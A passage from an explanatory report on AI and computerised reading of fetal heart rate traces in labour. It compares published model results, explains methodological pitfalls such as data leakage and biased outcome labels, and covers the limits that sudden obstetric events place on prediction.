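Ben M'Barek and colleagues trained the model on two of their three datasets at a time and tested it on the third. For the SPaM collection, they reported results separately for each hospital.

| Test births | Number | pH below 7.05 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-UHB (Brno, Czech Republic) | 552 | 40 | 0.74 |
| Beaujon hospital (near Paris) | 675 | 42 | 0.74 |
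| SPaM, Oxford | 100 | 20 | 0.81 |
| SPaM, Lyon | 100 | 20 | 0.87 |
| SPaM, Brno | 100 | 20 | 0.77 |

The SPaM scores are higher because the test set is easier. Its healthy babies all had a pH between 7.25 and 7.30, so it contains no borderline cases. The Beaujon set is unusually hard because the team included every baby with a pH below 7.15 but only one baby with a higher pH for each of these, so about 41% of the babies counted as unaffected had a pH between 7.05 and 7.15. The Beaujon score would probably be somewhat better on a set with the ordinary mix of births.

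CTU-UHB is the public Czech database that Ben M'Barek's later study of human readers also used. It is the only public set with raw signals, according to Mendis and colleagues. With only 40 affected babies, it gives imprecise estimates, and DeepCTG's AUC of 0.74 had a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.81. The hospital was also not completely new to the model, because the CTU-UHB recordings came from Brno, as did 100 of the SPaM births used in training.

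On CTU-UHB, DeepCTG did better than the majority verdict of nine obstetricians who had read the same traces. For this comparison, the researchers retrained DeepCTG to predict a pH below 7.15. The obstetricians' verdict identified 45% of the babies with a pH that low and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. At the same sensitivity, DeepCTG wrongly flagged 12%. The comparison doesn't show whether clinicians would make better decisions if they could see the model's score.

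Varisco and colleagues, from the same group, later trained a neural network on five datasets with 27,662 fetuses, of whom 464 had a pH of 7.05 or lower. When they held out each dataset in turn for testing, the AUC for that outcome ranged from 0.74 to 0.81. Despite using far more data and a more flexible model, the network was not obviously much better than the earlier equation based on four measurements, although the different test sets rule out a direct comparison.

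### How a neural network reads the raw signal

DeepCTG depends on an estimated baseline, which can be wrong in the ways described earlier. An Oxford group that includes Antoniya Georgieva used a measure called decelerative capacity, which does not need a baseline. The computer finds the moments when the heart rate is falling, lines them up, averages them, and measures how steep the average fall is. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that in 7,568 births this measure predicted a pH below 7.05 with an AUC of 0.665, compared with 0.606 for short-term variation.

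The group built a prototype called OxSys around decelerative capacity, which clinicians do not measure. It analyses 15 minutes of trace at a time, moving forward in five-minute steps, and takes account of thick meconium and pre-eclampsia. Mendis and colleagues summarise a test of version 1.5 on the records of 22,790 women. OxSys had a sensitivity of 43.3% for severe compromise, compared with 38.0% for the staff's decisions at the time, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.3). Its false-alarm rate was slightly lower (14.4% compared with 16.3%), and that difference was statistically significant.

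A convolutional neural network goes further and learns its own measurements. Its basic part is a filter, a short row of weights that slides along the signal. At each position, the network multiplies the readings by the weights and adds up the results. Take a heart rate that dips and recovers:

140, 140, 130, 115, 115, 128, 140

A filter with the weights +1, 0 and −1 subtracts the third reading in each group of three from the first. Its output is:

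10, 25, 15, −13, −25

The output is large and positive where the heart rate falls, and negative where it recovers. A second layer of filters works on the output of the first, so it can respond to combinations such as a steep fall followed by a slow recovery. Later layers cover longer stretches of the trace, and the last one combines the results into a single score.

The network's weights start as random numbers. The training algorithm compares the network's score for each trace with what happened to the baby, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, some filters may resemble a guideline feature and others may not. An hour of trace at four readings a second contains 14,400 heart rate values, so a network has far more opportunity than a four-feature model to find subtle patterns, but also to memorise noise.

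The best-known network for labour, by Petrozziello and colleagues, also comes from Oxford. It uses the heart rate, the contractions and a measure of signal quality from the last 60 minutes. *Rapid detection of fetal compromise using input length invariant deep learning* (Mendis, Palaniswami and colleagues, 2024) notes that 76% of the contraction signals were too poor to use and entered the network as zeros. It also cites a study by Bakker and colleagues in which only 2% of external contraction recordings were adequate in the first stage of labour, compared with 40% of those from a catheter inside the uterus.

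Petrozziello's network was trained on more than 30,000 births. On CTU-UHB, it detected 58% of babies with a pH below 7.05 while wrongly flagging 15% of the rest. When Mendis and colleagues rebuilt the network and trained it on CTU-UHB alone, a set about 50 times smaller, sensitivity fell to 45.5%. *Prediction of Fetal Blood Pressure during Labour with Deep Learning Techniques* describes the Oxford archive as 58,488 recordings made between 1993 and 2011, but all are from high-risk pregnancies at one hospital, so a network trained on them reflects that hospital's patients and practices in those years.

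### Testing earlier in labour

A score based on the last hour before birth is available only once the birth is already happening. Petrozziello's network can't simply run on a shorter trace, because its input must be the same length as the traces it was trained on.

Mendis and colleagues designed a network called FHR-LINet to remove this restriction. It passes the heart rate through three parallel filter layers and then two more in sequence, and averages each filter's output over the whole trace. A 20-minute trace and a 60-minute trace both produce one number per filter, so the final layers always receive the same number of inputs. However, the averaging can hide a brief event in a long trace.

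The researchers ran FHR-LINet on the first 15 minutes of the last hour, then added five minutes at a time until it raised an alarm or the hour ended. When it wrongly flagged 15% of unaffected babies, it detected 56.5% of affected ones, compared with 58% for the Oxford network. There were only 40 affected babies, so that difference is less than one baby. FHR-LINet needed about 45 minutes of recording on average to make a prediction, instead of 60.

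They also trained and tested versions of FHR-LINet on only the earlier parts of the hour, which showed more directly how quickly predictions get worse without the later data.

| Part of the last hour analysed | Time left when analysis ends | Sensitivity at 85% specificity | Sensitivity at 80% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 minutes | None | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| First 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 39.5% | 51.5% |
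| First 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 28.5% | 36.0% |

Flagging babies at random would catch 15% of affected babies at 85% specificity and 20% at 80% specificity. Half an hour before birth, the network did better than chance but missed nearly two-thirds of affected babies even at 80% specificity. Some of the drop in performance comes from having less signal to analyse. DeepCTG's AUC also fell, from 0.76 to 0.68, when Ben M'Barek and colleagues gave it only the last ten minutes instead of the last 30. But many of the missed babies may still have been healthy half an hour before birth, in which case no model could have identified them.

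Asfaw, Jordanov and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Predicting Adverse Birth Outcomes*, trained several networks to predict severe compromise at birth from the first 20 minutes of the recording in 51,449 term births. A model like this could at best find fetuses that are already unwell or poorly equipped for labour, because it cannot detect an oxygen shortage that starts hours later.

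### Published results side by side

Reviews disagree on how well trained models perform because the studies they cover test very different tasks. Many and Many (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics*, put the typical AUC at 0.60 to 0.70. They cite a multicentre study in which a network trained on cord pH reached an AUC of only about 0.68 for predicting a pH below 7.20, roughly the same as expert clinicians. Yet engineering papers regularly report accuracy above 95%.

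Four recent studies cover most of this range:

- Breda, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in an abstract in *Poster Session 1*, used births at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2023. Their network predicts a pH below 7.20 or a one-minute Apgar score below 7.
- Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated interpretation of cardiotocography using deep learning in a nationwide multicenter study*, collected traces from 14 South Korean hospitals. Their network predicts whether obstetricians would call a five-minute piece of trace abnormal.
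- Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid-FHR*, combined a network with 45 measured features to predict a pH below 7.15.
- Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Objective interpretation of intrapartum cardiotocography images using attention-guided convolutional neural networks*, trained a network on pictures of traces that clinicians had sorted into FIGO categories, then tested it against cord pH.

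| Study | Births in the study or training set | What the model predicts | Trace used | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multicentre study cited by Many and Many | – | pH below 7.20 | – | – | AUC about 0.68 |
| DeepCTG 1.0, Ben M’Barek and colleagues | 975 | pH below 7.05 | Last 30 minutes | CTU-UHB | AUC 0.74 |
| Later network, reported by Varisco and colleagues | 27,662 | pH 7.05 or lower | – | Each of five datasets in turn | AUC 0.74–0.81 |
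| Oxford network, reported by Mendis and colleagues | Over 30,000 | pH below 7.05 | Last 60 minutes | CTU-UHB | 58% sensitivity at 85% specificity |
| FHR-LINet, Mendis and colleagues | 552 | pH below 7.05 | Growing part of last 60 minutes | CTU-UHB, parts held back in turn | 56.5% sensitivity at 85% specificity |
| Breda and colleagues | 62,299 | pH below 7.20 or low Apgar | Last 30 minutes | 50 vaginal births, half affected | AUC 0.83 |
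| Park and colleagues | 22,522 | Obstetricians' label | Five-minute pieces | Three other hospitals | AUC 0.86–0.90 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 524 | pH below 7.15 | Last 30 minutes | 80 births from CTU-UHB, half affected | 96.8% accuracy |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1,622 | FIGO category, tested on pH below 7.05 | 20 minutes | CTU-UHB | 95.65% accuracy |

The results in the last column can't be ranked because the studies measured different things in different babies. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about cardiotocography research as a whole in *Research progress of artificial intelligence applications in obstetrics*.

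### Why some scores are so high

Predicting an obstetrician's opinion is easier than predicting a baby's blood chemistry, because the opinion depends mostly on what is visible in the trace. A public collection from the University of California, Irvine, contains measured features, but no raw signals, for 2,126 records that three experts classified. O'Sullivan and colleagues list a model that reached 93% accuracy on a manually labelled set of that size. This shows that software can reproduce a classification, as older rule-based programs could.

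Park and colleagues defend expert labels by arguing that obstetricians rarely use predictions of acidaemia and instead assess the fetus in real time from specific patterns. They had two obstetricians label each piece of trace independently and a senior colleague settle any differences. Their network performed well at three hospitals that had supplied no training data, which is a stronger test than most studies include.

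However, the Korean labels were only loosely related to how the babies did. In the main dataset, babies with an abnormal trace had an average five-minute Apgar score of 8.7, compared with 8.9 for the others. Doctors intubated 10.5% of the babies with an abnormal trace and 5.9% of the others. The study counts all variable decelerations as abnormal, although they are the most common kind in labour and usually harmless, so a network that reproduced these labels perfectly would also reproduce their false alarms.

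Zhou and colleagues counted 44 affected babies among the 552 in the CTU-UHB database. A program that called every trace normal would therefore be 92% accurate, so an accuracy of 95.65% is an improvement of less than 4 percentage points.

They also report an AUC of 0.99, which is difficult to reconcile with training the network to separate normal traces from suspicious and pathological ones. The three experts described earlier labelled 539 CTU-UHB traces, 390 of them as suspicious or pathological. If the network had classified them the same way, it would have flagged at least 346 babies with a normal pH, and its accuracy would have been at most 36%. Either the clinicians who labelled the Chinese traces used the categories very differently from those experts, or the test was less independent than it appears.

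Zhao and colleagues tested their model on a balanced set of 40 affected and 40 unaffected babies. It had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 97.5%, so about 97% of the babies it flagged were affected. That share would be much lower on a labour ward, where far fewer babies are affected. If 2% of babies were affected, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 44% of those flagged would be affected.

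Small test sets also make results imprecise. If the 50 births in the Cedars-Sinai test were split evenly between those with and without the outcome, the 95% interval around the AUC of 0.83 would run from about 0.71 to 0.95. The study's margin of 0.01 is far too narrow to reflect this uncertainty. With more than 62,000 births available, the researchers could have held back several thousand for testing.

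**Test data that influence the model.** The births in a test set should not be used in any way to build the model. Many and Many call violations of this rule data leakage and give the example of ultrasound frames from the same fetus appearing in both the training and test sets.

The same thing can happen with traces. Suppose a researcher cuts the trace from the last hour of each labour into ten overlapping 15-minute pieces, shuffles them all, and sets aside a fifth for testing. Nearly every test piece will have a neighbour from the same labour in the training set, often with ten minutes of identical signal. A network can score well by recognising the fetus. Artificial examples cause a similar problem if the researcher creates them from the whole dataset before splitting it.

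Zhao and colleagues avoided that mistake by using artificial traces only for training. But they tried different settings for the network, reported the test-set score for each, and kept the settings that did best. With one setting, the score was only 0.92 or 0.93. Choosing settings with the test results in view tends to favour those that happen to suit the 80 babies in the test set. This alone probably doesn't explain a result so far above DeepCTG's on the same database. Until someone tests the model at another hospital, its 96.8% is not good evidence of how it would perform there.

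DeepCTG has a milder version of this problem. Ben M'Barek and colleagues chose its four features using all three datasets, including the births on which they later tested the model. The alternatives they compared scored nearly the same, so the effect is probably small.

**Excluded births.** *Multimodal learning for fetal distress diagnosis* reports an accuracy of 96.3% on CTU-UHB after rejecting recordings with more than 10% of the signal missing. In the same database, Mendis and colleagues found that less than 20% of the signal was missing for 59% of unaffected babies but only 32% of affected ones. A strict quality filter therefore removes a larger share of the affected babies, whom the model is meant to detect, and hospitals still have to assess women in labour whose traces are poor.

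Breda and colleagues required a good signal in the 30 minutes before birth, which left only vaginal births. In the two datasets for which Ben M'Barek and colleagues recorded the type of delivery, excluding caesareans would have removed 20 of the 82 babies with a pH below 7.05. It would also have removed many of the labours in which staff had to make the hardest decisions. Recording often stops before a caesarean, and the baby's condition can change in the meantime. This does not seem a strong reason to exclude caesareans, because DeepCTG was only slightly less accurate for them than for other births (AUC 0.74 and 0.76).

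### What the birth outcome fails to record

Even if all these faults were corrected, the outcome used for training would still be a problem. Staff want to prevent the brain injury hypoxic-ischaemic encephalopathy (HIE), but it affects only 1 to 3 babies per 1,000 in rich countries. O'Sullivan and colleagues calculate that even at the higher rate, a hospital would need more than 30,000 births to collect 100 cases. Researchers therefore train models on cord pH, although most babies with a low pH recover completely.

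Cord pH also has practical faults. Hospitals often measure it only in the vein, where it can be much higher than in the artery if the cord was compressed shortly before birth. Many hospitals test only some babies. At Cedars-Sinai, 6,379 of the 62,299 babies had a pH result, and 53% of those results were below 7.20, presumably because staff tested the babies they were worried about. Most of the babies the network learned to treat as healthy therefore had a good Apgar score but no pH result.

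A single label for a whole labour also doesn't show when the fetus began to run short of oxygen. Suppose a fetus is well until ten minutes before birth and is then born with acidaemia. If a researcher cuts the last hour into the same ten pieces and labels each one "acidaemia", only the last two include any of the period of oxygen shortage. The other eight train the model to associate healthy traces with acidaemia. O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest that experts could mark the abnormal stretches by hand, but this would bring back the disagreements that outcome labels were meant to avoid.

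The most serious difficulty is that staff read the trace and act on it, which can change the outcome. Suppose that 20 fetuses in 1,000 labours would develop severe acidaemia if nobody intervened. Staff recognise the danger in 12 and deliver them in time, so only 8 are born with a low pH. A perfect model would flag all 20, but a study based on birth outcomes would record 8 correct flags and 12 false alarms.

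A model trained on these births may also learn that the most recognisable warning signs are fairly safe. The 12 rescued babies probably had those signs, and the training data label them all as healthy, although they were healthy only because staff responded. If a hospital then relied on the model instead of its staff, babies with the same signs would no longer get that response.

The same effect distorts comparisons with clinicians. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that Petrozziello's network had a sensitivity of 50% with 14% false positives on past births, while clinical practice had a sensitivity of 31% with 15% false positives. An intervention that saved the baby counts as a false positive for the clinicians, while a low score from the network for the same birth counts as correct. The comparison therefore favours the network, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how many of the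 babies would have come to harm if clinicians had not intervened.

Ben M'Barek and colleagues suggest using the pH of blood taken from the fetal scalp during labour, which shows the baby's condition before most interventions. They also propose accounting for the reason for each caesarean. Both would improve the labels, but staff take scalp samples mainly when they are already worried, so those labels would come from an unusual group of labours. A randomised trial avoids the problem because it compares the babies' outcomes directly and doesn't require deciding whether each alert was correct.

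### Alarms per 1,000 labours

The next table shows the results a labour ward could expect from Petrozziello's network, calculated from its reported sensitivity and false-positive rate. The calculation assumes that 10 in every 1,000 babies are affected, which is close to the rate of metabolic acidosis in INFANT.

| | Affected babies flagged (of 10) | Unaffected babies flagged (of 990) | Share of flags that are correct |
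|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford network | 5 | 139 | 3.5% |
| Clinical practice | 3 | 149 | 2.0% |

On these figures, the network would detect about two more affected babies than clinical practice, with about ten fewer false alarms. That would be a worthwhile improvement if it held up in use. But staff would still get an alarm in one in seven labours, and 28 of every 29 alarms would be for babies born without acidaemia. If the network had the same sensitivity for HIE, which affects 2 per 1,000 babies, it would detect one affected baby for every 140 false alarms.

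These figures describe one reading of the last hour. On a ward, the software would have to run throughout labour, because nobody knows which hour will be the last. If it wrongly flagged 14% of healthy fetuses each hour and the hours were independent, 70% of them would have at least one false alarm in eight hours. The real figure should be lower, because a fetus with an unusual trace tends to trigger repeated alarms and decelerations are less common early in labour. To measure it, developers would have to run the model on complete labours and count every alarm, including those that later cleared.

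## Sudden events in labour and the limits of prediction

A model can respond only to heart rate changes that have already begun, however well it interprets the trace. When the oxygen supply fails suddenly, those changes may start only minutes before the fetus is harmed. The best known causes of sudden failure, which doctors call sentinel events, are cord prolapse, placental abruption, uterine rupture and shoulder dystocia.

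### How the oxygen supply fails

| Event | What happens | Speed | Trace before | Trace after it begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cord prolapse | A loop of cord slips down past the fetus, which then presses on it | Seconds to minutes | Usually normal | A sudden, prolonged deceleration |
| Placental abruption | The placenta comes away from the uterus, and only the attached part still supplies oxygen | Minutes to hours, depending on how much separates | Often none, because the mother is at home | Decelerations, loss of variability or a persistently slow rate |
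| Uterine rupture | The uterus tears, usually along a caesarean scar, and the placenta may detach | Minutes | Normal or already abnormal | Decelerations, then a persistently slow rate |
| Shoulder dystocia | The head is out but a shoulder is stuck, so the cord may be squeezed and the baby can't breathe properly | Minutes | Normal or abnormal | Often little usable signal |

*Fetal heart rate evolution patterns in cerebral palsy* (Hasegawa, Nakao and colleagues, 2022) examined traces from Japanese children with severe cerebral palsy, 32 of whom had had a cord prolapse. In 69% of those 32, the trace was normal on admission and then showed a sudden, prolonged fall in heart rate, compared with only 17% of the children whose cerebral palsy was not linked to the cord.

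An emergency in labour does not always injure the baby. *Uterine rupture risk during trial of labor after one cesarean* covers 11,947 Swedish women who attempted a vaginal birth after a caesarean. The uterus ruptured in 216 of them (1.8%). After a rupture, 19.3% of babies had a cord pH below 7.00 and 4.6% developed HIE.

Oxygen shortage can also build up gradually over repeated contractions. As the decelerations deepen, variability shrinks and finally disappears. *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* puts the usual time from adequate oxygen to acidaemia at about an hour.

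### Prediction and detection

Prediction, which means warning of an event before its cause exists, is easily confused with detection, which means recognising the event once it has begun. In studies of computerised CTG, a model that "predicts" acidaemia at birth is often detecting an oxygen shortage already under way.

Software that reads the fetal heart rate can detect a cord prolapse but not predict one, because the cord has no effect on the heart until something compresses it. O'Sullivan and colleagues write that in uterine rupture, too, the trace may change only during the event. Software can also detect an abruption if the mother is already on a monitor. It helps very little in shoulder dystocia, since the midwife can see that the shoulders have not followed the head.

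Medical notes can add a rough prediction. A caesarean scar makes uterine rupture much more likely, but in the Swedish data a program that predicted rupture for every woman with a scar would have been wrong 98 times in 100. Such a warning can help a woman decide where and how to give birth, but staff can't use it to decide when to operate.

Software can do much more when a baby deteriorates slowly, because it can detect the early signs of oxygen shortage and use them to predict injury if nothing changes. Reynolds, Murray and colleagues (2022) tested how early such signs appear in *Fetal heart rate patterns in labor and the risk of neonatal encephalopathy*. They compared 118 traces from healthy babies with traces from 52 babies who were born at a Dublin hospital and had moderate or severe HIE. One of the researchers marked the features of the traces without knowing any clinical details, and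 an algorithm then graded each 15-minute segment by NICE's criteria.

The number of suspicious segments separated the two groups better than any other single category-based measure (AUC 0.76), which suggests that staff should consider how long a trace has been mildly abnormal as well as how abnormal it is now. A model combining the numbers of suspicious, pathological and total segments had an AUC of 0.78. At 95% specificity, it identified 17 of the 52 affected babies, a median of 2 hours 18 minutes before delivery.

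That would be ample time to act, but the model would have given no warning for two-thirds of the affected babies. If HIE affected 1 baby in 1,000, the model would also flag about 150 healthy babies for each affected one.

### How much HIE follows a sudden event

The largest count comes from *Obstetric emergencies as antecedents to neonatal hypoxic ischemic encephalopathy, does parity matter?* (2018), which covers 692,428 Swedish births. It found 464 cases of moderate or severe HIE, using cooling treatment as the marker. Obstetric emergencies, which included the four events above and eclampsia (seizures in the mother), had occurred in 133 of these cases, or 29%. The share was 21% for cases in first births and 37% for those in later births.

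Locatelli, Lambicchi and colleagues (2020), in *Is perinatal asphyxia predictable?*, recorded a sentinel event before 6 of 16 cases of HIE at four Italian hospitals. Three other cases had neither a sentinel event nor an abnormal trace in the last hour. With so few cases, these proportions are very uncertain.

*Characteristics of Deliveries Resulting in Neonatal Hypoxic Ischemic Encephalopathy* gives a fuller picture of what the trace showed. It found 102 cases in 144,904 births at three American hospitals and recorded whether the trace had variability, accelerations or both, which are signs of a fetus that is coping. Its figures divide the cases as follows:

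| Course of labour | Babies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Birth within two hours of the mother's arrival | 19 | 19% |
| Sentinel event in a longer labour | 4 | 4% |
| Neither sign on arrival | 13 | 13% |
| At least one sign on arrival, neither in the last half hour | 39 | 38% |
| At least one sign on arrival and in the last half hour | 27 | 26% |

Better interpretation would most likely have helped the 39 babies in the fourth row, because their traces worsened during monitoring and there was time to respond. The 27 in the last row are harder to interpret. A trace can keep its variability and still have serious decelerations, so some of those traces may have contained warnings that this simple measure missed.

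### Injury before labour and other causes

In *Fetal heart rate pattern in term or near-term cerebral palsy*, Nakao, Okumura and colleagues sorted 1,069 consecutive Japanese cases of severe cerebral palsy by how the trace changed between admission and birth. Using severe cerebral palsy as the outcome instead of HIE brings in many more children whose injury had nothing to do with labour.

| Pattern | Cases | Share |
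|---|---|---|
| Persistently slow from the start | 84 | 8% |
| Otherwise abnormal from the start | 232 | 22% |
| Normal, then a sudden prolonged fall | 167 | 16% |
| Normal, then gradual deterioration | 170 | 16% |
| Normal throughout | 212 | 20% |
| Unclassified | 204 | 19% |

About 30% of the traces were abnormal on admission, though some of those injuries were probably recent. Where the researchers knew the cause of a persistently slow heart rate, it was placental abruption in 64 of 73 cases, so many of those fetuses had probably suffered a sudden event on the way to hospital. Among the 337 babies whose injury seemed to begin during labour, almost exactly half deteriorated gradually. Readers agreed only moderately on the trace patterns (kappa 0.59).

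If a fetus already has brain damage, a program may correctly classify its trace as abnormal, but delivery can't reverse the damage. Monitoring before labour won't reliably find these fetuses, because many babies with later problems had traces that met the Dawes–Redman criteria.

Other conditions make a fetus more vulnerable to an ordinary labour. Lovers and colleagues explain that maternal fever and inflammation can amplify the effects of mild oxygen shortage, while growth restriction, infection and placental disease weaken the fetus's ability to adapt. They cite an analysis by Steer and colleagues in which small babies were 5.4 times as common in the group with poor outcomes, and babies born slightly early 4.2 times as common. Two fetuses with the same decelerations may therefore face very different risks, and a cut-off based on heart rate alone will not suit both.

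Researchers disagree about how much newborn brain injury begins before labour. *Neonatal encephalopathy*, a review, describes an influential study by Badawi and colleagues in Western Australia, which compared 164 affected babies with 400 others. Of the affected babies, 69% had risk factors only from before labour, and 5% had them only from during labour. But the study had no cord blood results or CTG findings, so it could easily have missed an oxygen shortage in labour. A risk factor before labour also doesn't show that the injury happened then.

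A later group of researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion. 2 Minute Medicine's *Antepartum and intrapartum events both linked to neonatal HIE* quotes their view that events during labour are a necessary part of the path to this kind of acute injury. They excluded babies with an identifiable infection, metabolic disorder or other specific cause. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from whom each study included, since Badawi and colleagues looked for the causes of any encephalopathy, while the later group considered only the kind that looked like oxygen shortage.

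Many cases remain unexplained even after a careful search. Locatelli and colleagues cite a large registry in which half the babies with encephalopathy had no sign of asphyxia or inflammation. Labour probably accounts for more of the harm where care is poorer. Another review, *Neonatal Encephalopathy*, estimates that oxygen shortage in labour contributes to 30% of cases in developed countries and 60% in developing ones.

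### The minutes available

After the oxygen supply fails, staff have to notice the change, decide what to do, move the mother to theatre and deliver the baby. An alert can shorten only the time taken to notice and perhaps to decide.

In Britain, NICE asks hospitals to perform the most urgent caesareans within 30 minutes of the decision in most situations. The most useful evidence on the effect of delay comes from a 2009 Hong Kong study by Leung and colleagues of emergency caesareans for a slow fetal heart rate. When the cause was irreversible, such as cord prolapse, abruption or rupture, cord pH was about 0.011 lower for each extra minute between the fall in heart rate and birth. This is an average across babies, and in many of them some blood was probably still getting through. If the cord is completely blocked, pH may fall considerably faster.

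The next table applies that average to a hypothetical cord prolapse in two hospitals. The fetus starts with a pH of 7.25. Birth takes place 15 minutes after the decision to deliver in hospital A and 30 minutes after it in hospital B. In both hospitals, an alert brings staff to the bedside five minutes sooner.

| | A, no alert | A, with alert | B, no alert | B, with alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff notice | 8 min | 3 min | 8 min | 3 min |
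| Staff decide to operate | 11 min | 6 min | 11 min | 6 min |
| Birth | 26 min | 21 min | 41 min | 36 min |
| Cord pH | 6.96 | 7.02 | 6.80 | 6.85 |

In hospital A, the alert keeps the baby's pH just above 7.00, the level below which doctors worry most about HIE. In hospital B, the baby is severely acidaemic with or without the alert, even though the hospital meets the 30-minute target. The alert may still limit the damage, because injury doesn't begin abruptly at 7.00. But cutting the time to theatre by 15 minutes would help three times as much as noticing the problem five minutes sooner.

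An alert makes no difference if staff already know about the emergency. In shoulder dystocia, for example, the midwife starts trying to free the shoulder at once, and a heart rate alarm would only be a distraction.

Many abruptions begin when the woman is not being monitored. Yamada's *Abruptio placentae-induced cerebral palsy* studied Japanese cases in which an abruption had led to cerebral palsy. Delivery came an average of 47 minutes after admission. Yamada's main recommendation was to get women to hospital sooner after their symptoms start, which does not depend on reading the trace.

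Staff have more time when a fetus deteriorates gradually. If a fetus takes an hour to become acidaemic and an urgent caesarean takes 30 minutes, staff have about half an hour to notice the problem and decide what to do. They can often use some of that time to stop oxytocin and see whether the trace recovers. In the older study behind K2's software, staff took an average of 128 minutes to recognise a severely abnormal trace. An accurate alert could shorten that delay by an hour or more.

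### A ceiling on what better reading can prevent

Suppose that sudden events cause 30% of HIE, another 30% begins before labour, and the remaining 40% develops gradually while the fetus is on a monitor. The share for sudden events roughly matches the Swedish count of emergencies, and the share that begins before labour roughly matches the Japanese share of traces that were abnormal on admission. The remaining 40% is close to the 38% of American cases in which reassuring signs disappeared during labour.

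Software that detected every gradual deterioration could then prevent at most 40% of HIE, and only if staff responded to every warning in time. If they prevented HIE in half of those babies, the reduction would be 20%. The table shows how many women a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting each reduction, if HIE affects 1 baby in 1,000 without the software.

| | HIE per 100,000 births | Reduction | Women needed |
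|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 100 | – | – |
| Perfect reading, every baby saved | 60 | 40% | About 157,000 |
| Perfect reading, half saved | 80 | 20% | About 706,000 |

INFANT, with about 47,000 women and 39 cases of encephalopathy, was less than a third the size needed to test even the perfect system. A trial that measured metabolic acidosis could be far smaller, but it would give weaker evidence that the software prevents brain injury.

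The assumed shares are rough, and they overlap. An abruption at home is a sudden event that also makes the trace abnormal on admission, so adding the two shares counts it twice and sets the ceiling too low. Quick detection could also save some babies from sudden events. If it saved a quarter of those babies, the ceiling would rise from 40% to 47.5%. But the 40% could also be too high, because it includes every remaining case, and some of those fetuses may give no readable warning on the trace.

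Nakao and colleagues estimate that closer attention to early gradual changes might prevent up to 16% of severe cerebral palsy. Their figure is lower mainly because so much cerebral palsy has other causes. It is an upper limit because reaching it would require staff to recognise and rescue every fetus in the gradual group.

### Whether sudden events had earlier warnings

Software could predict more cases if some events that look sudden had warning signs that staff missed. Excessive contractions are the most plausible example, because staff can often reduce them and software can count them if the contraction signal is good enough.

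The Italian cases give this argument some support. Of the 281 babies with asphyxia, 52 were born after labours with five or more contractions in ten minutes for at least half an hour. In 22 of these labours, the heart rate trace was normal in the last hour, so a program that ignored contractions would have found nothing abnormal. Excessive contractions also preceded 4 of the 16 cases of HIE. These included two of the four cases in which the child developed cerebral palsy, and one of the three with neither a sentinel event nor an abnormal trace.

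K2's software missed excessive contractions in some of the worst INFANT cases. A program that detected them might prevent some harm by warning about the cause before the heart rate changes. That would be closer to true prediction than anything it could do with the heart rate alone.

Locatelli and colleagues studied only babies with asphyxia, so they did not count excessive contractions in healthy births. Without that comparison, we cannot estimate from these data how much the contractions raised the risk or how many false alarms a warning would produce.

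The Japanese case reviews show that the distinction between sudden and gradual deterioration is not always clear. Six of the 32 fetuses with a cord prolapse had repeated decelerations before the final fall in heart rate. Nakao and colleagues discuss the causes in 67 babies who deteriorated gradually. Of these, 21% had an abruption, so an abruption can sometimes give warning. Another 13% had an inappropriate forceps or vacuum delivery, which better decisions might have prevented.

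The same reviews also limit the argument, since about two-thirds of the cord prolapses followed a normal trace. Warning signs in the mother were uncommon too. Yamada found high blood pressure before the abruption in only one of 22 women, and protein in the urine without high blood pressure in five.

*Intrapartum risk factors for CP* studied Japanese fetuses that were healthy when labour began, and linked substandard care to 2.2 times the odds of cerebral palsy after encephalopathy. Hindsight may have inflated that figure. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the trace contained an earlier warning, because substandard care can also mean a slow response to an emergency.

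The evidence therefore supports reclassifying some "sudden" cases as "preventable", especially those with excessive contractions, but not treating most cord prolapses or abruptions as failures to read the trace.

### Signals beyond the heart rate

Some researchers want to measure oxygen or brain activity more directly. In June 2026 the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) announced the teams for Making Obstetrics Care Smart, a four-year, $90.7 million programme.

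Three teams are developing tests that staff could use when a woman arrives in labour to identify fetuses whose placentas may not supply enough oxygen during labour. Two of them analyse molecules from the placenta and fetus in small samples, such as the mother's blood, and the third is building a wearable ultrasound device. These tests would be predictive in the strict sense, because staff would do them before the oxygen shortage. They could help staff decide whom to watch most closely, but a fetus with a healthy placenta can still be harmed by a prolapsed cord.

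Five other teams are developing sensors for use during labour:

| Team | What it plans to measure |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | Blood flow and oxygen, using light, together with fetal brain activity |
| Columbia University | Fetal and maternal electrical signals, using a belt and an ear sensor |
| Tulane University | Oxygen in the placenta and fetus, using light and sound |
| University of New South Wales | Blood flow to the uterus during contractions, using ultrasound |
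| Wavelet Medical | Electrical activity in the fetal brain |

ARPA-H wants a single wireless monitor that combines the heart rate, contractions and two other signals, and uses AI to estimate the fetus's oxygen level and recommend what staff should do next.

The most relevant animal evidence concerns brain activity. *Adaptive shut-down of EEG activity predicts critical acidemia* describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly squeezed the umbilical cords of fetal sheep to imitate contractions. During decelerations, the brain's electrical waves became smaller and faster as the acidaemia worsened. These experiments imitate gradual deterioration, so they provide little evidence about a cord that closes completely without warning. Recording such faint signals through the abdomen of a woman in labour is also much harder than recording them with electrodes on a sheep's brain.

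New sensors would probably help most by reducing false alarms. If two fetuses have the same decelerations, a reliable oxygen reading could show which one is coping and keep the other's mother from waiting too long for surgery. In a complete cord compression, the heart rate falls within moments, so a second signal would mostly confirm what the heart rate already shows.

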